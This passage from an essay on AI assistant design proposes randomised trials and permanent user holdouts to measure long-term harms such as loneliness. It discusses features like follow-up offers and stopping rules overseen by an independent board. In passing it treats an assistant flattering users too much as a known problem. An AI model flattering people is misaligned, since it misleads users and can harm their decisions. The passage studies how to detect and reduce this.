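A partial solution is to randomise an improvement. A company that suspects its assistant flatters people too much can give a randomly chosen group a version that flatters less. Nobody receives a worse assistant than the one already on the market, and comparing the two groups still estimates the effect of flattery.

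### A permanent random holdout

Companies could overcome several of these limits with a permanent holdout. When people sign up, the company randomly selects a small percentage and never gives them a particular feature. It adds new people to the holdout every month, so it can always compare users with and without the feature after one month, one year or three years.

Suppose the feature is a follow-up offer at the end of each reply, such as "Shall I help you work out what he really meant?" One in a thousand new users, chosen at random, never sees these offers. Both groups receive the same model upgrades, and holidays and news stories affect them equally. The company surveys everyone in both groups, including people who have left, and asks about loneliness, regretted decisions and contact with friends.

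Randomly assigning a feature such as follow-up offers lets researchers measure its long-term effects on ordinary users without recruiting volunteers willing to change their habits. Researchers treat time spent chatting as an outcome of the feature, so they don't have to compare people who chose to chat for different lengths of time. If the group with follow-up offers chats for longer and is lonelier a year later, the offers caused both differences, though the extra time may not have caused the loneliness.

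A holdout can also detect rare harms. Because the company knows the rate of harm among its many millions of other users almost exactly, a holdout of about 130,000 people would be enough to detect a doubling of a monthly risk of 1 in 10,000. An evenly divided trial would need 235,000 people per group. Following the holdout for a year would further reduce the number of people it needs.

The company's choice of outcome measures matters as much as how long it runs the trial. If it kept a permanent holdout but tracked only ratings and retention, it would spend years repeating the mistake OpenAI made in its April 2025 A/B tests.

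Like staged rollouts, holdouts work better for a single feature or style of reply than for a whole assistant. People kept on an old model would also miss its successor's safety improvements. Even with a single feature, some people in the holdout will encounter it in another company's product, which makes the estimated effect smaller. Dropout can still bias survey results, especially if the feature affects who replies.

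A company also needs a rule for ending the holdout. If the feature harms people, it would be wrong to keep giving it to millions of users just to extend the comparison. If the feature prevents harm, the people in the holdout should get it. An independent board could set the stopping thresholds before the first results arrive and check the results against them at fixed intervals, since a company that profits from the feature has a reason to keep waiting for more data.
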